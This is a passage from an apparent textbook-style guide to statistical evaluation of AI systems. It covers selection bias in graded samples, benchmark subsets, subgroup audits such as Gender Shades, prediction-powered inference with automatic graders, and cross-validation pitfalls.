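Evaluators who plan to weight their results should avoid giving any group a tiny chance of selection. If one question in the city's log had a 1 in 5,000 chance, it would represent 5,000 questions in the weighted results, and its answer alone could move the estimate by 50 percentage points.

### Why size does not cure selection

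When the chances are unknown, weighting cannot remove the bias and a larger sample may not help either. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity in 2018 that shows why:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

The error is the difference between the sample average and the population average. Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample, *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and *ρ* is the correlation, across the whole population, between the outcome and an indicator that equals 1 for cases in the sample and 0 for the rest.

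The identity holds for any sample, whatever the selection method. The covariance between the indicator and the outcome equals *f* times the error, and it also equals *ρ* times the product of the two standard deviations. The indicator's standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), so setting the two expressions equal and dividing by *f* gives the formula.

Suppose a company has graded 50,000 of its assistant's million conversations, so *f* is 0.05, and the correlation is 0.029. Then √((1 − *f*)/*f*) is 4.36, and the error is 0.029 × 4.36 × *σ*, or 0.126*σ*. A simple random sample of *n* conversations has a typical error of about *σ*/√*n*, so the 50,000 grades are about as accurate as grades for 63 randomly chosen conversations.

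If the assistant succeeds in 70% of conversations, *σ* is 0.46 and the error is 5.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval, which assumes random selection, would extend only 0.4 points either side of the estimate. Kawano and colleagues cite Meng's summary of this paradox, that we fool ourselves more surely as the data grow.

A correlation of 0.029 would be negligible in most research, but it is large compared with what random selection produces. With a million cases, that is typically about 0.001 in either direction. At a given correlation, the formula depends on the fraction of conversations graded, not the number. If the correlation were still 0.029, grading 500 of 10,000 conversations, or 500,000 of 10 million, would still be only as informative as grading 63 chosen at random.

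No one can calculate the correlation from the sample alone, because it depends on the outcomes of the ungraded cases. The identity is more useful for planning, when an evaluator can consider what correlation is plausible given how cases reach the graders, and whether a few hundred random cases would be more informative than the large collection already available.

### An experiment with skewed samples

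Kawano and colleagues tested this kind of selection on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 100 and chose which response to continue from. The chosen responses averaged 81.7 and the rest averaged 54.1. Since the dataset includes ratings for all 68,371 responses, the researchers could compare the ratings in any sample with those in the full set.

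Researchers drew samples in which a chosen response was only 0.54 times as likely to appear as a rejected one. A company's sample could be skewed in a similar way if its reviewers looked mainly at conversations that had gone badly. The researchers then calculated averages and 95% intervals for each combination of model and conversation type, as if the samples were random, and repeated the exercise 100 times.

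When the sample contained 5% of the responses, the correlation between selection and rating had a magnitude of 0.029, as in the example above. Kawano and colleagues say the resulting bias matches that of a typical opt-in online survey panel. Judging from the selection rates and average ratings, estimated satisfaction was 3 to 4 points too low overall. The bias persisted in larger samples, and the 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time.

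Extra cases reduce the error only if they are drawn through a less skewed process. In this experiment, if rejected responses keep entering at about twice the rate of chosen ones, the correlation rises from 0.029 in a 5% sample to about 0.042 in a 10% sample. That rise offsets the fall in the factor √((1 − *f*)/*f*) in Meng's identity, so the error stays the same.

The researchers had set the selection probabilities themselves, so the Horvitz-Thompson estimator could have removed the bias. Evaluators of live traffic rarely know these probabilities. They can model how cases reached the graders, but they cannot confirm the model from the graded cases alone. Prediction-powered inference, a correction method covered in the next section, fails for the same reason unless it accounts for the selection process. Because the skew was artificial, the experiment does not show how often real review queues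 are this skewed, but a twofold difference in selection rates was enough to make the intervals unreliable.

### Google Flu Trends and the Apple Heart Study

Friedrich and colleagues criticise two large datasets as unrepresentative. One is Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu outbreaks from people's search queries and considerably overestimated how common flu was. The other is the Apple Heart Study, which tested whether the Apple Watch could detect atrial fibrillation, a form of irregular heartbeat. The study had more than 400,000 participants, but their average age was 41, and the condition mainly affects older people.

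The overestimate in Google Flu Trends is a fair example of a huge dataset giving a wrong answer, but weaker evidence that unrepresentative data were the cause. People who search the web may differ from those who don't, which is a sampling problem. However, healthy people may also search for flu symptoms after seeing a news report, and a search engine may change the queries it suggests. These problems make searches a less reliable sign of illness, and they would remain even if the data covered everyone in the country.

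Such search data could still help show when an outbreak is growing, if the overestimate stays roughly constant. Checking that requires regularly comparing the data with official case counts, so searches can supplement those counts but not replace them.

Discussing the Apple Heart Study, Friedrich and colleagues wrote that atrial fibrillation occurs "almost exclusively" in people over 65. One of those colleagues, Friede (2025), later described it more cautiously in *AI in Clinical Trials* as most prevalent in patients over 65. Younger participants could reveal something about whether the watch detects the condition if the milder description is right, but almost nothing if the stronger one is. In either case, they show how often the watch raises a false alarm in younger people.

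A study with an average age of 41 can also include many older participants. If 5% of the 400,000 were over 65, that would be 20,000 people, enough for a precise result for that age group. They would still be volunteers with a smartwatch, who may be healthier than other people their age.

The share of alerts that are correct is the figure that transfers least well, because it depends on how common the condition is. For example, if a watch detects 95% of cases and gives a false alarm to 1% of people without the condition, a larger share of its alerts will be correct in a group where the condition is common than in one where it is rare.

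| Group of 100,000 people (invented data) | With the condition | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 200 | 190 | 998 | 16% |
| Older | 5,000 | 4,750 | 950 | 83% |

The same device looks poor in one group and good in the other, and combining them gives a figure that applies to neither. The criticism by Friedrich and colleagues is therefore fair if someone uses the study's overall results to draw conclusions about older patients. It would be less fair as a verdict on the whole study, because whether a sample is representative depends on the target population. An average age of 41 could be about right if the target is everyone who wears the watch.

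### Random or selected subsets of a benchmark

Sampling from a benchmark is simpler, because the evaluator has a complete list of the questions. Evaluators use a subset to save money. Kawano and colleagues report that testing one language model on HELM, a major collection of benchmarks, can cost $9,337 in fees. However, only a minority of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used random or stratified sampling to choose their questions, so a subset can at best represent the benchmark and not real use.

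Researchers have developed many ways to choose a few questions that predict a model's score on the full test. Most rely on older models' results. Anchor Points, for example, groups questions on which older models perform similarly and keeps one from each group. This is purposive selection, and as with the Italian census sample that Neyman questioned, a subset that matches the full set on known quantities may not match it on a new one.

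*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods of predicting benchmark scores, using 19 benchmarks. Each method could use full results from older models but only 50 questions for each new model. In one test, the researchers divided the models into "old" and "new" at random. In the other, the old models were the weakest half and the new ones were the top 30%. The table gives the average error for some of the methods, in percentage points.

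| Method, with 50 questions | New models similar to old | New models stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, plus regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Anchor Points (weighted average) | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| GP-IRT, which models question difficulty | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression is fitted to the older models' results and predicts a model's full score from its results on the 50 questions. When the new models were similar to the older ones, it greatly improved the estimates even with randomly drawn questions, so careful selection of the questions was not the main source of the gain. When the new models were stronger, the regression had to extrapolate beyond the data it was fitted to, and its error was nearly three times that of the plain average.

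Only AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) beat the plain average in both tests. It predicts the new model's result on every question from the older models' results, then uses the random sample to estimate and remove the average error of those predictions. Poor predictions therefore make it less precise but do not bias it in large samples. Its advantage with stronger models was modest and almost disappeared with 200 questions.

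In Zhang and colleagues' averages for similar models, the best regression method using 50 questions had an error of 2.7 points, compared with 3.3 for the plain average of 100 random questions. These results do not support their conclusion that no method beats random sampling with twice as many questions.

Many evaluators care more about which of two models is better than about their exact scores. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measures how far apart two models' scores must be on the full benchmark for a subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from MMLU, the gap had to be 20 points for a random sample and 12.5 for tinyBenchmarks, a method based on question difficulty. The Anchor Points method did best at this size, but no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart.

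By about 250 questions, random sampling was competitive on the three larger benchmarks, and every method could separate models 2 points apart. By 1,000 questions, Anchor Points had become the worst method. Yauney and colleagues suggest this is because some of its groups were very large, so one question represented many. Small subsets are least useful for comparing similar models. Among 32 8-billion-parameter models, about half of all pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and no subset of 25 questions could reliably rank those pairs.

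Two papers from 2026 report that better selection does help. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, choose questions that are informative about the full score but don't duplicate one another. They then predict the score with a regression that also uses pairs of questions. With 30 older models, this was more accurate than the random baselines proposed by Zhang and colleagues, but it performed poorly with very few. The method still learns from older models how the chosen questions relate to the full score, so a much stronger new model could cause the same problem as in the table.

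In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) select test questions with a method called BestRand. It runs a few cheap models on a large random pool of questions, draws many random subsets from the pool, and keeps the subset on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. The target model's score is its plain average on that subset, with no regression.

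Across 44 text benchmarks and a range of subset sizes, the average error was 2.9 points for BestRand, 3.2 for ZipBench (another selection method), 3.5 for a single random draw, 3.7 for TinyBenchmarks and 6.5 for Anchor Points. BestRand also outperformed rival methods when the new models differed from the cheap ones in score range, family or release date.

Ling and colleagues explain why a random draw of questions is usually good but occasionally poor. Language models tend to fail on the same questions, so a subset that happens to be easy raises every model's score, and testing more models does not average this error away. This shared error matters for a claim about one model's accuracy, but much less for a ranking of models tested on the same subset, because it largely cancels out when their scores are subtracted.

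The best choice depends on how much the new model resembles the old ones. A developer who tests successive versions of one model during training can expect them to be similar, so a selected subset with regression may save a lot of computing. For a new model that may be stronger than all its predecessors, a random sample of several hundred questions is safer, possibly with an AIPW correction or a check like BestRand's.

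## Measuring subgroups and correcting automatic graders with few human labels

Even when test cases represent the intended use well, an average can hide failure, because a system may do badly on a small group and well on everyone else. Evaluators therefore also report results for each subgroup, a practice called disaggregated evaluation. This takes many more graded cases than a single average does, so much of the work is in getting reliable subgroup results from few human grades.

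### Gender Shades

The best-known example is a study of commercial software that labelled faces as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) first examined two existing sets of test photographs. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A and 7.4% in Adience, so a classifier could have mislabelled all of them and still been right more than 92% of the time on either set.

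The researchers built a new test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which have many women in parliament and populations at opposite ends of the range of skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each person a final skin type on a six-point scale, and the three lightest types were grouped as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". Darker women made up 21.3% of the set. In April and May 2017, the researchers ran three companies' classifiers on it.

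| Share of faces mislabelled | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

If the Microsoft classifier had the same four subgroup error rates but was tested on a population with IJB-A's proportions, its overall error would be only 2.2%. Splitting the results by one characteristic at a time also understates the problem. Microsoft's error was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker people, compared with roughly twice those rates or a little less for darker women.

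The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so photograph quality might have explained the gap in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where resolution was comparable to Europe's and members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's classifier made errors there only on darker women, and it misclassified 23.8% of them. This makes photograph quality an unlikely explanation for the whole gap, although the South African set had only about 27 lighter women, and a classifier with a true error rate of 10% could plausibly make no mistakes on so few. Buolamwini and Gebru also cautioned that skin tone itself might not be the cause, since it may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

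All three companies soon released new versions. In a repeat of the test in August 2018, the gap in error rate between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, mislabelled 31.4% and 22.5% of darker women. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker women on its own version of the test, compared with 17.0% in the repeat audit. It had counted only predictions made with more than 99% confidence, which changes the estimand.

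### Later tests of face matching

Matching two photographs of a face is a different task from labelling its sex. A matching system makes a false positive when it matches photographs of different people, and a false negative when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. In its 2019 report on demographic effects, NIST found that false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates varied much less. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running summary of such tests, explains that poor lighting or a badly angled camera can cause false negatives. False positive rates differ between groups even with excellent photographs, possibly because a group was under-represented in the training data. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that the differences remained in September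 2026.

A good headline figure can hide large differences between subgroups. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) evaluated the software that UK police use to search about 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the software found the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the collection. But its false positive rate varied widely between groups. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The 5.5% figure is an average of 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

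The Home Office reports that a replacement algorithm can run at settings with no significant variation between groups. This is less reassuring if few people were tested in each group, because small samples rarely produce significant differences.

### When pooling reverses a comparison

Pooling subgroups can also make the better of two systems look worse. Suppose the city from the earlier examples runs its old and new benefits assistants side by side for a month and sends most questions in other languages to the new one.

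| Correct answers (invented data) | English | Other languages | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 680 of 800 (85%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 780 of 1,000 (78%) |
| New assistant | 180 of 200 (90%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 660 of 1,000 (66%) |

The new assistant does better in both groups but 12 points worse overall, because most of its questions came from the harder group. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. To correct for it, the city can weight both assistants' results to the same mix of questions. With 90% English, as in the city's log, the new assistant scores 87% and the old one 81.5%. The reversal does not occur if both assistants answer the same questions, and assigning questions at random makes a reversal unlikely in a large test.

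Splitting the data can make a comparison less fair if the system's behaviour affects which group a conversation falls into. If the city grouped conversations by length, it might compare the old and new assistants on long conversations. But a poor assistant can make a conversation long by misunderstanding the first question, so the two groups would contain different kinds of requests. It is safer to group by characteristics fixed before the system responds, such as the language of the question.

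### Correcting a cheap grader

Reporting on many subgroups quickly uses up the available human grades. If an assistant is right 74% of the time, grading 50 of its answers gives an accuracy estimate with a standard error of 6.2 percentage points. A city that wanted even this precision for each of 40 groups would need 2,000 grades.

A language model can grade answers far more cheaply than people can. Kawano and colleagues paid about six dollars to have one score all 68,371 responses in PRISM, the dataset of rated conversations described in the previous section. But automatic graders make mistakes, and some favour whichever answer comes first. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of comparisons between two chatbot answers; random guessing would give 50%.

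Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which machine-learning researchers introduced under that name in 2023, combines the two kinds of grade. It works like AIPW in the previous section, but with an automatic grader supplying the predictions. The automatic grader marks every case, and people mark a random sample of the same cases. The estimate is

*F* + (*h* − *f*)

where *F* is the grader's average over all cases, and *h* and *f* are the human and automatic averages in the random sample. The true human average over all cases equals *F* plus the average gap between human and automatic grades over all cases. Nobody knows that gap, but the gap in a random sample estimates it without bias. The estimate is therefore right on average however bad the grader is.

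Suppose the automatic grader marks 82% of the city's 10,000 answers as correct. Benefits officers then grade 400 of them, drawn at random.

| 400 random answers (invented data) | Grader: correct | Grader: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer: correct | 283 | 13 | 296 |
| Officer: wrong | 41 | 63 | 104 |
| Total | 324 | 76 | 400 |

The officers passed 74% and the grader passed 81%, so the grader's pass rate was 7 points too high. Subtracting 7 points from 82% gives an estimate of 75%.

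The officers' grades alone have a standard error of 2.2 points. The standard error of the corrected estimate depends mainly on how much the gap between the officers' and the grader's grades varies from answer to answer. For pass-or-fail grades, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the variance of the gap is the share of disagreements minus the square of the average gap. Here the two disagree on 54 answers, or 13.5%, so the variance is 0.135 − 0.07² = 0.130. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.8 points. The grader's average over the 10,000 answers adds almost nothing to this error. Without the grader, officers would need to mark about 590 answers to reach the same precision.

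Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the PPI formula is identical to one that the survey statisticians Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) makes the same connection. Survey statisticians typically had census or administrative records for everyone, used them to predict the answer they wanted, and corrected the predictions with a sample. Mozer argues that evaluators can therefore use fifty years of work on variance, sample allocation and checks. PPI researchers have added accessible software and ways to estimate other quantities.

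### Tuning the correction

A poor grader can still make the estimate less precise. In the example, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one based on the officers' grades alone if the grader and the officers disagreed on more than about 20% of answers. The 68% agreement found for GPT-5.2 would be too low to help when two chatbots are evenly matched, unless nearly all its mistakes favoured the same chatbot.

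The remedy is to multiply the grader's contribution by a weight *λ*:

*h* + *λ*(*F* − *f*)

A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 ignores the automatic grader. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, and that a well-chosen weight gives it a variance no larger than that of an estimate from the human grades alone. When the grader has marked far more cases than people have, the best weight is the covariance of the human and automatic grades divided by the variance of the automatic grades. The tuned version, PPI++, is equivalent to the older generalised regression estimator.

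In the invented example, the best weight is 0.70. The estimate is still about 75%, and its standard error falls a little further, to 1.7 points. In general, using the best weight multiplies the standard error from human grades alone by √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between human and automatic grades. A correlation of 0.63, as here, cuts the standard error by 22%, but a correlation of 0.3 cuts it by only 5%. In practice, evaluators estimate the weight from the same human grades, so the gain is less certain when there are very few.

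### Each group needs its own correction

A correction that is right on average may be wrong for every subgroup. Suppose the automatic grader is 5 points too generous on English answers and 25 on the rest. If 90% of answers are in English, it is 7 points too generous overall. Subtracting 7 points from both groups leaves the English result 2 points too low and the non-English result 18 points too high, which makes the difference between the groups look 20 points smaller than it is.

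Mozer proves this for experiments that compare two groups of texts. The bias equals the difference between the grader's average errors in the two groups, and more human grades do not reduce it. The same applies to a comparison of two AI systems if the grader scores one of them more leniently. Estimating a separate correction for each group or system solves this. The evaluator must also use one version of the grader throughout, because an update partway through could change its errors.

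Separate corrections bring back the shortage of human grades, especially for small groups such as the speakers of a single language.

### Borrowing information from other groups

The US Census Bureau statisticians Robert Fay and Roger Herriot faced a similar shortage when they estimated incomes in small places. The method they published in 1979 combines each group's own estimate with a prediction from a model fitted to all the groups. The model might predict the human average in each group from the automatic grader's average there. The combined estimate is

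*γ* × own estimate + (1 − *γ*) × prediction, with *γ* = *σ*²/(*σ*² + *d*)

where *d* is the variance of the group's own estimate and *σ* is the typical distance between a group's true average and its prediction. A noisy estimate moves a long way towards the prediction, which statisticians call shrinkage, and a precise one hardly moves.

Suppose *σ* is 6 points and the model predicts 70% for two languages. In both, officers found that half the answers were correct.

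| Language (invented data) | Graded | Own estimate | Standard error | Weight *γ* | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 39 | 50% | 8 points | 0.36 | 63% |
| Spanish | 625 | 50% | 2 points | 0.90 | 52% |

If the model is right, the standard error for Polish falls from 8 points to 4.8. The evaluator accepts some bias in the estimates for individual groups in return for smaller errors overall.

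### Tests on a benchmark and on rated conversations

Kawano and colleagues combined these steps, using the tuned correction to estimate each group's average and then applying Fay–Herriot shrinkage, which they call prediction-powered smoothing. A second version also pools information across groups in the same broader category. They tested both versions on two datasets where they knew every outcome, drawing a random 10% from each group 100 times.

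The first dataset held phi-4's results on 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types. These questions have answer keys, so sampling would reduce the number of model runs rather than the amount of human grading. In place of an automatic grader, the researchers used results from earlier models to predict phi-4's. They used a weak predictor, the answers of a single model that specialises in mathematics, and a strong one, the share of earlier models that answered each question correctly. A 10% sample gave about 27 questions per type.

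The second dataset, PRISM, was divided into 63 combinations of language model and conversation type, with about 108 sampled ratings in each. The automatic grader, GPT-5-nano, predicted each participant's rating from 1 to 100. Some versions also used details of the conversation, including the length of the response. The table shows the typical error for a group, in percentage points for phi-4 and rating points for PRISM.

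| Method | phi-4, weak predictor | phi-4, strong predictor | PRISM, grader | PRISM, grader and details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled results only | 8.2 | 8.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| PPI, untuned | 10.6 | 7.4 | not reported | not reported |
| Tuned correction | 8.0 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Tuned, with shrinkage | 7.5 | 6.1 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Tuned, with shrinkage by category | 7.2 | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

With the weak predictor, untuned PPI did worse than using no predictor, but tuning fixed this. Shrinkage reduced the error further. On PRISM, the best method had a smaller error (1.5) than plain averages from a sample twice as large (1.7).

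Most of the benefit of shrinkage came from the information in the prediction. Shrinking phi-4's plain averages towards a single overall average reduced the error only from 8.2 to 8.0. An automatic grader can be useful here even if it is unreliable on single cases. GPT-5-nano's scores correlated at only 0.40 with individual ratings but at 0.93 with the averages of the 63 groups, because many of its individual errors cancelled out.

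The best PRISM result may be hard to match elsewhere because the conversation details included whether the participant had chosen the response over the alternatives, which is closely tied to the rating. Most deployed assistants show one response at a time and don't collect this information.

No method was best in every column, so an evaluator has to choose one without knowing the true averages. Kawano and colleagues developed a form of cross-validation for this choice. It repeatedly fits each method to four fifths of the sample and compares the resulting estimates with the remaining fifth. The held-out fifth is noisy, and ordinary cross-validation includes that noise in its estimate of the method's error. On PRISM, ordinary cross-validation overstated the chosen method's error fourfold, while their version, which corrects for the noise, overstated it by only 7%.

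### What the corrections cannot repair

All these methods need humans to grade a random sample of answers. If the officers grade only answers that residents complained about, the gap they find reflects the automatic grader's mistakes on those answers, which may differ from its mistakes on the rest.

In the earlier PRISM experiment with too many rejected responses, for example, the untuned correction would have removed less than a fifth of the bias. The grader, GPT-5-nano, scored chosen responses only about 5 points above rejected ones, while people's scores differed by about 28 points.

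Shrinkage can also hide a group that really is unusual. In the invented example, suppose the assistant's true accuracy in Polish is 50%. The combined estimate would then average 63%, and its 95% interval would contain the true figure only about 12% of the time. In Kawano and colleagues' tests, the intervals contained the true figure close to 95% of the time, but that is an average over all groups, and it can hold even if the intervals for one or two unusual groups usually miss it.

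This matters most when the evaluation is meant to find groups that the system serves badly, as in *Gender Shades*. An evaluator can publish each group's own estimate next to the combined one, and treat a large difference between the two as a reason to collect more human grades for that group. With 625 grades instead of 39, the Polish result would have moved by only 2 points.

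## Splitting data for training, validation and testing

The methods so far apply to a finished system. Developers still building one often have a single collection of labelled cases, which they need both to build the system and to test it. The same cases cannot serve both purposes. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each case the label of the most similar case in its training data. If a developer tests it on that data, the most similar case is the case itself, so the classifier makes no errors even if the labels were assigned at random.

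### What each part of a split is for

Suppose the city wants a classifier that sends each resident's question to the right office. The city has 6,000 past questions labelled with the correct office, and ten candidate versions of the classifier.

1. Divide the questions at random into a training set of 4,000, a validation set of 1,000 and a test set of 1,000.
2. Fit all ten versions on the training set.
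3. Score them on the validation set and keep the best one.
4. Score that version once on the test set and report the result.

The last step is necessary because the winner's validation score is usually too high. Suppose all ten versions are actually 75% accurate. Each validation score then has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of the ten will average about 77% by luck alone. With only 200 validation questions, it would average nearly 80%. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the excess smaller. The test score does not have this bias, because the test questions were not used to choose the winner. If the city dislikes the test result, changes the classifier and tests again on the same questions, the test set becomes a second validation set.

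A team that only writes prompts for an existing language model may have no training set of its own. It still needs validation and test sets, because picking the best of ten prompts is the same kind of selection as picking the best of ten trained models.

A random split supports a conclusion about a wider population only if the cases came from that population at random. In *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning*, Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026) treat the split as the second of two random draws, after the draw of the sample from the population. If both are simple random draws, the test cases are a random sample of everything outside the training set, and the errors on them give an unbiased estimate of the errors on unsampled cases. The COVID-19 study had only the second draw.

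### Cross-validation

The city has 6,000 questions, so it can hold back 2,000 for testing and still have enough for training. A hospital with 100 patients has a harder choice, because holding back 30 for testing leaves at most 70 for training, and an accuracy of 75% on the 30 test patients has a standard error of 8 percentage points.

*K*-fold cross-validation uses every case for both training and testing, but never tests a model on a case used to train it. In the five-fold version, the hospital divides its 100 patients at random into five folds of 20. It fits a model on four folds, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. It then averages the 100 results to estimate performance. Each model is trained on only 80 patients, so the estimate is somewhat pessimistic if more data would still improve the model. Leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each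 fold is a single case, nearly removes this bias, but it requires one fit per case and its estimates can vary more from sample to sample. Most researchers use five or ten folds.

Developers can also use cross-validation to choose settings, by running it for each candidate setting and keeping the one with the lowest error. That lowest error is too optimistic an estimate of future performance, for the same reason the winning validation score is. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested this on simulated data in which the two classes did not differ, so any apparent success was false. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, they found that the error estimate for the tuned model was biased and that nested cross-validation gave an almost unbiased one. The statistician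 Mervyn Stone had already described nested cross-validation in the 1970s.

Nested cross-validation puts one cross-validation loop inside another. The developer sets aside each of five outer folds in turn and runs a complete cross-validation on the other four to choose the settings. They then fit a model with those settings on all four folds and test it on the one set aside. With 20 candidate settings and five inner folds, this takes 505 model fits, compared with 100 for ordinary cross-validation. Different outer folds may lead to different settings, so the result describes the whole procedure, including the tuning.

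### What cross-validation estimates

After cross-validation, developers normally fit a final model on all the data. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* warns that the cross-validated error belongs to the method of building models and not to any specific model. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, made this precise by separating two quantities:

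- the error of the model fitted to the data at hand
- the average error of the models that the same method would produce from other samples of the same size

They proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to different datasets better than it estimates the error of the particular model fitted. The proof assumes that the linear model is correct and that the noise follows a bell curve with constant spread. The fitted coefficients are then statistically independent of the residuals, which are the gaps between the observed and fitted outcomes. For given input variables, the model's true error depends only on the coefficients and the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, so the estimate carries no information about whether this particular model is better or worse than average. A developer would learn as much about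 this model's error by cross-validating another dataset with the same inputs and newly drawn outcomes.

The distinction between a method's average error and the error of one fitted model matters most when there are many variables relative to the number of cases, and the two are nearly equal when there are few variables and many cases. The proof covers only linear regression, although other researchers had noticed the weak relationship before. A researcher comparing two methods usually wants the average, but a hospital about to install one model wants that model's error, which it can estimate directly by testing the finished model on cases kept out of training altogether.

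Confidence intervals from cross-validation are often too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated datasets with 90 cases and 1,000 variables, only four of which affected the outcome. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time. The usual formula treats the errors as independent, but each case also helps train the models tested on the other folds. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single run of cross-validation cannot give an unbiased estimate of the variance. Bates and colleagues instead run cross-validation repeatedly on parts of the data to measure the variance directly. They call this nested cross-validation, but it differs from the procedure of the same name used for tuning.

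Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tested 95% intervals based on the spread of five fold scores on about 1,800 public datasets. The intervals contained the model's score on a held-out half of the data only 55% of the time. Even with independent folds, coverage would have been only roughly 76%, because the held-out score used for the check has chance error of its own and the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small for a spread calculated from five numbers. The overlap between folds plausibly explains much of the remaining shortfall. Omitting the formula's division by √5, which makes the intervals more than twice as wide, raised coverage to about 87%.

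### Choosing the unit of splitting

The examples above split single cases at random, which is right only if the cases are unrelated. Medical datasets often have several rows per patient, and rows from the same hospital or month also resemble one another. If cases are related, the split should hold out whatever will be new when the model is in use. The table shows this for a model that reads chest X-rays.

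| Intended use | How to split |
|---|---|
| New patients at the same hospitals | By patient, with all of a patient's X-rays in one part |
| Hospitals that supplied no data | By hospital |
| A region that supplied no data | By region |
| Next year's X-rays | By date, training on earlier X-rays and testing on later ones |
| Later X-rays of patients already on file | By date within each patient |

In the last row, the same patient can appear in both the training and test sets, because the hospital will use the model on returning patients. If next year's X-rays will mostly come from new patients, the test set should contain later X-rays from patients who are not in the training set. A later section covers testing at new hospitals.

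When patients have several records each, splitting the records at random almost guarantees that some patients will appear in both the training and test sets. Suppose each patient has four X-rays and the developer puts a random 80% of all X-rays in the training set. For about 99% (1 − 0.2³) of the test X-rays, the training set will contain at least one other X-ray of the same patient. The model can then score well by recognising a patient's anatomy or the settings of a particular scanner.

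*On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"* (Varga, 2026) examines the testing of a system that Liu and Szirányi built to let rescue drones recognise ten gestures, such as a call for attention, from video of people on the ground. Liu and Szirányi filmed six people, split the video frames at random into 90% for training and 10% for testing, and reported accuracy above 99%. One person is more than 10% of a group of six, so the test set had to contain people the model had trained on. Neighbouring video frames are also nearly identical, so a random split puts near-copies of training frames in the test set. A rescue drone will have to recognise gestures from people it was not trained on, and this test gives no evidence of how well it would do so.

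Varga also points out that accuracy was slightly higher on the test frames than on the training frames. This is weaker evidence, because common training software measures the two in different ways. Varga did not repeat the test with a split by person, so the size of the inflation is unknown. Such a test would train on five people and test on the sixth, once for each person, and would give only six independent results regardless of the number of frames.

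For data ordered in time, the equivalent is walk-forward testing, which, for example, trains on January to June and tests on July, then trains on January to July and tests on August. Roth compared it with random splits on 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, keeping the training sets the same size. Random splits gave a ROC-AUC that was 0.023 higher on average, but it was higher on only 57% of the datasets. The largest difference was on credit-card fraud data, where it was 0.12 with a subsample of 20,000 transactions but fell to 0.013 with all 284,000. On 92 datasets of currency prices, where past prices should be of little use in predicting future ones, the average difference was −0.006. The effect of splitting by time therefore varies greatly between datasets, and a developer who has run only a random split cannot tell how large it is for their own data.

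### Selecting variables before splitting

A split by the right unit still fails if the developer has already used the test cases' outcomes. A standard teaching simulation has 50 cases, half in each of two classes, and 5,000 variables of pure noise. No classifier can beat guessing, so the true error rate is 50%. An analyst picks the 100 variables that correlate most strongly with the class labels across all 50 cases, then cross-validates a nearest-neighbour classifier on those 100 alone. Over 50 repetitions, the average cross-validated error was 3%.

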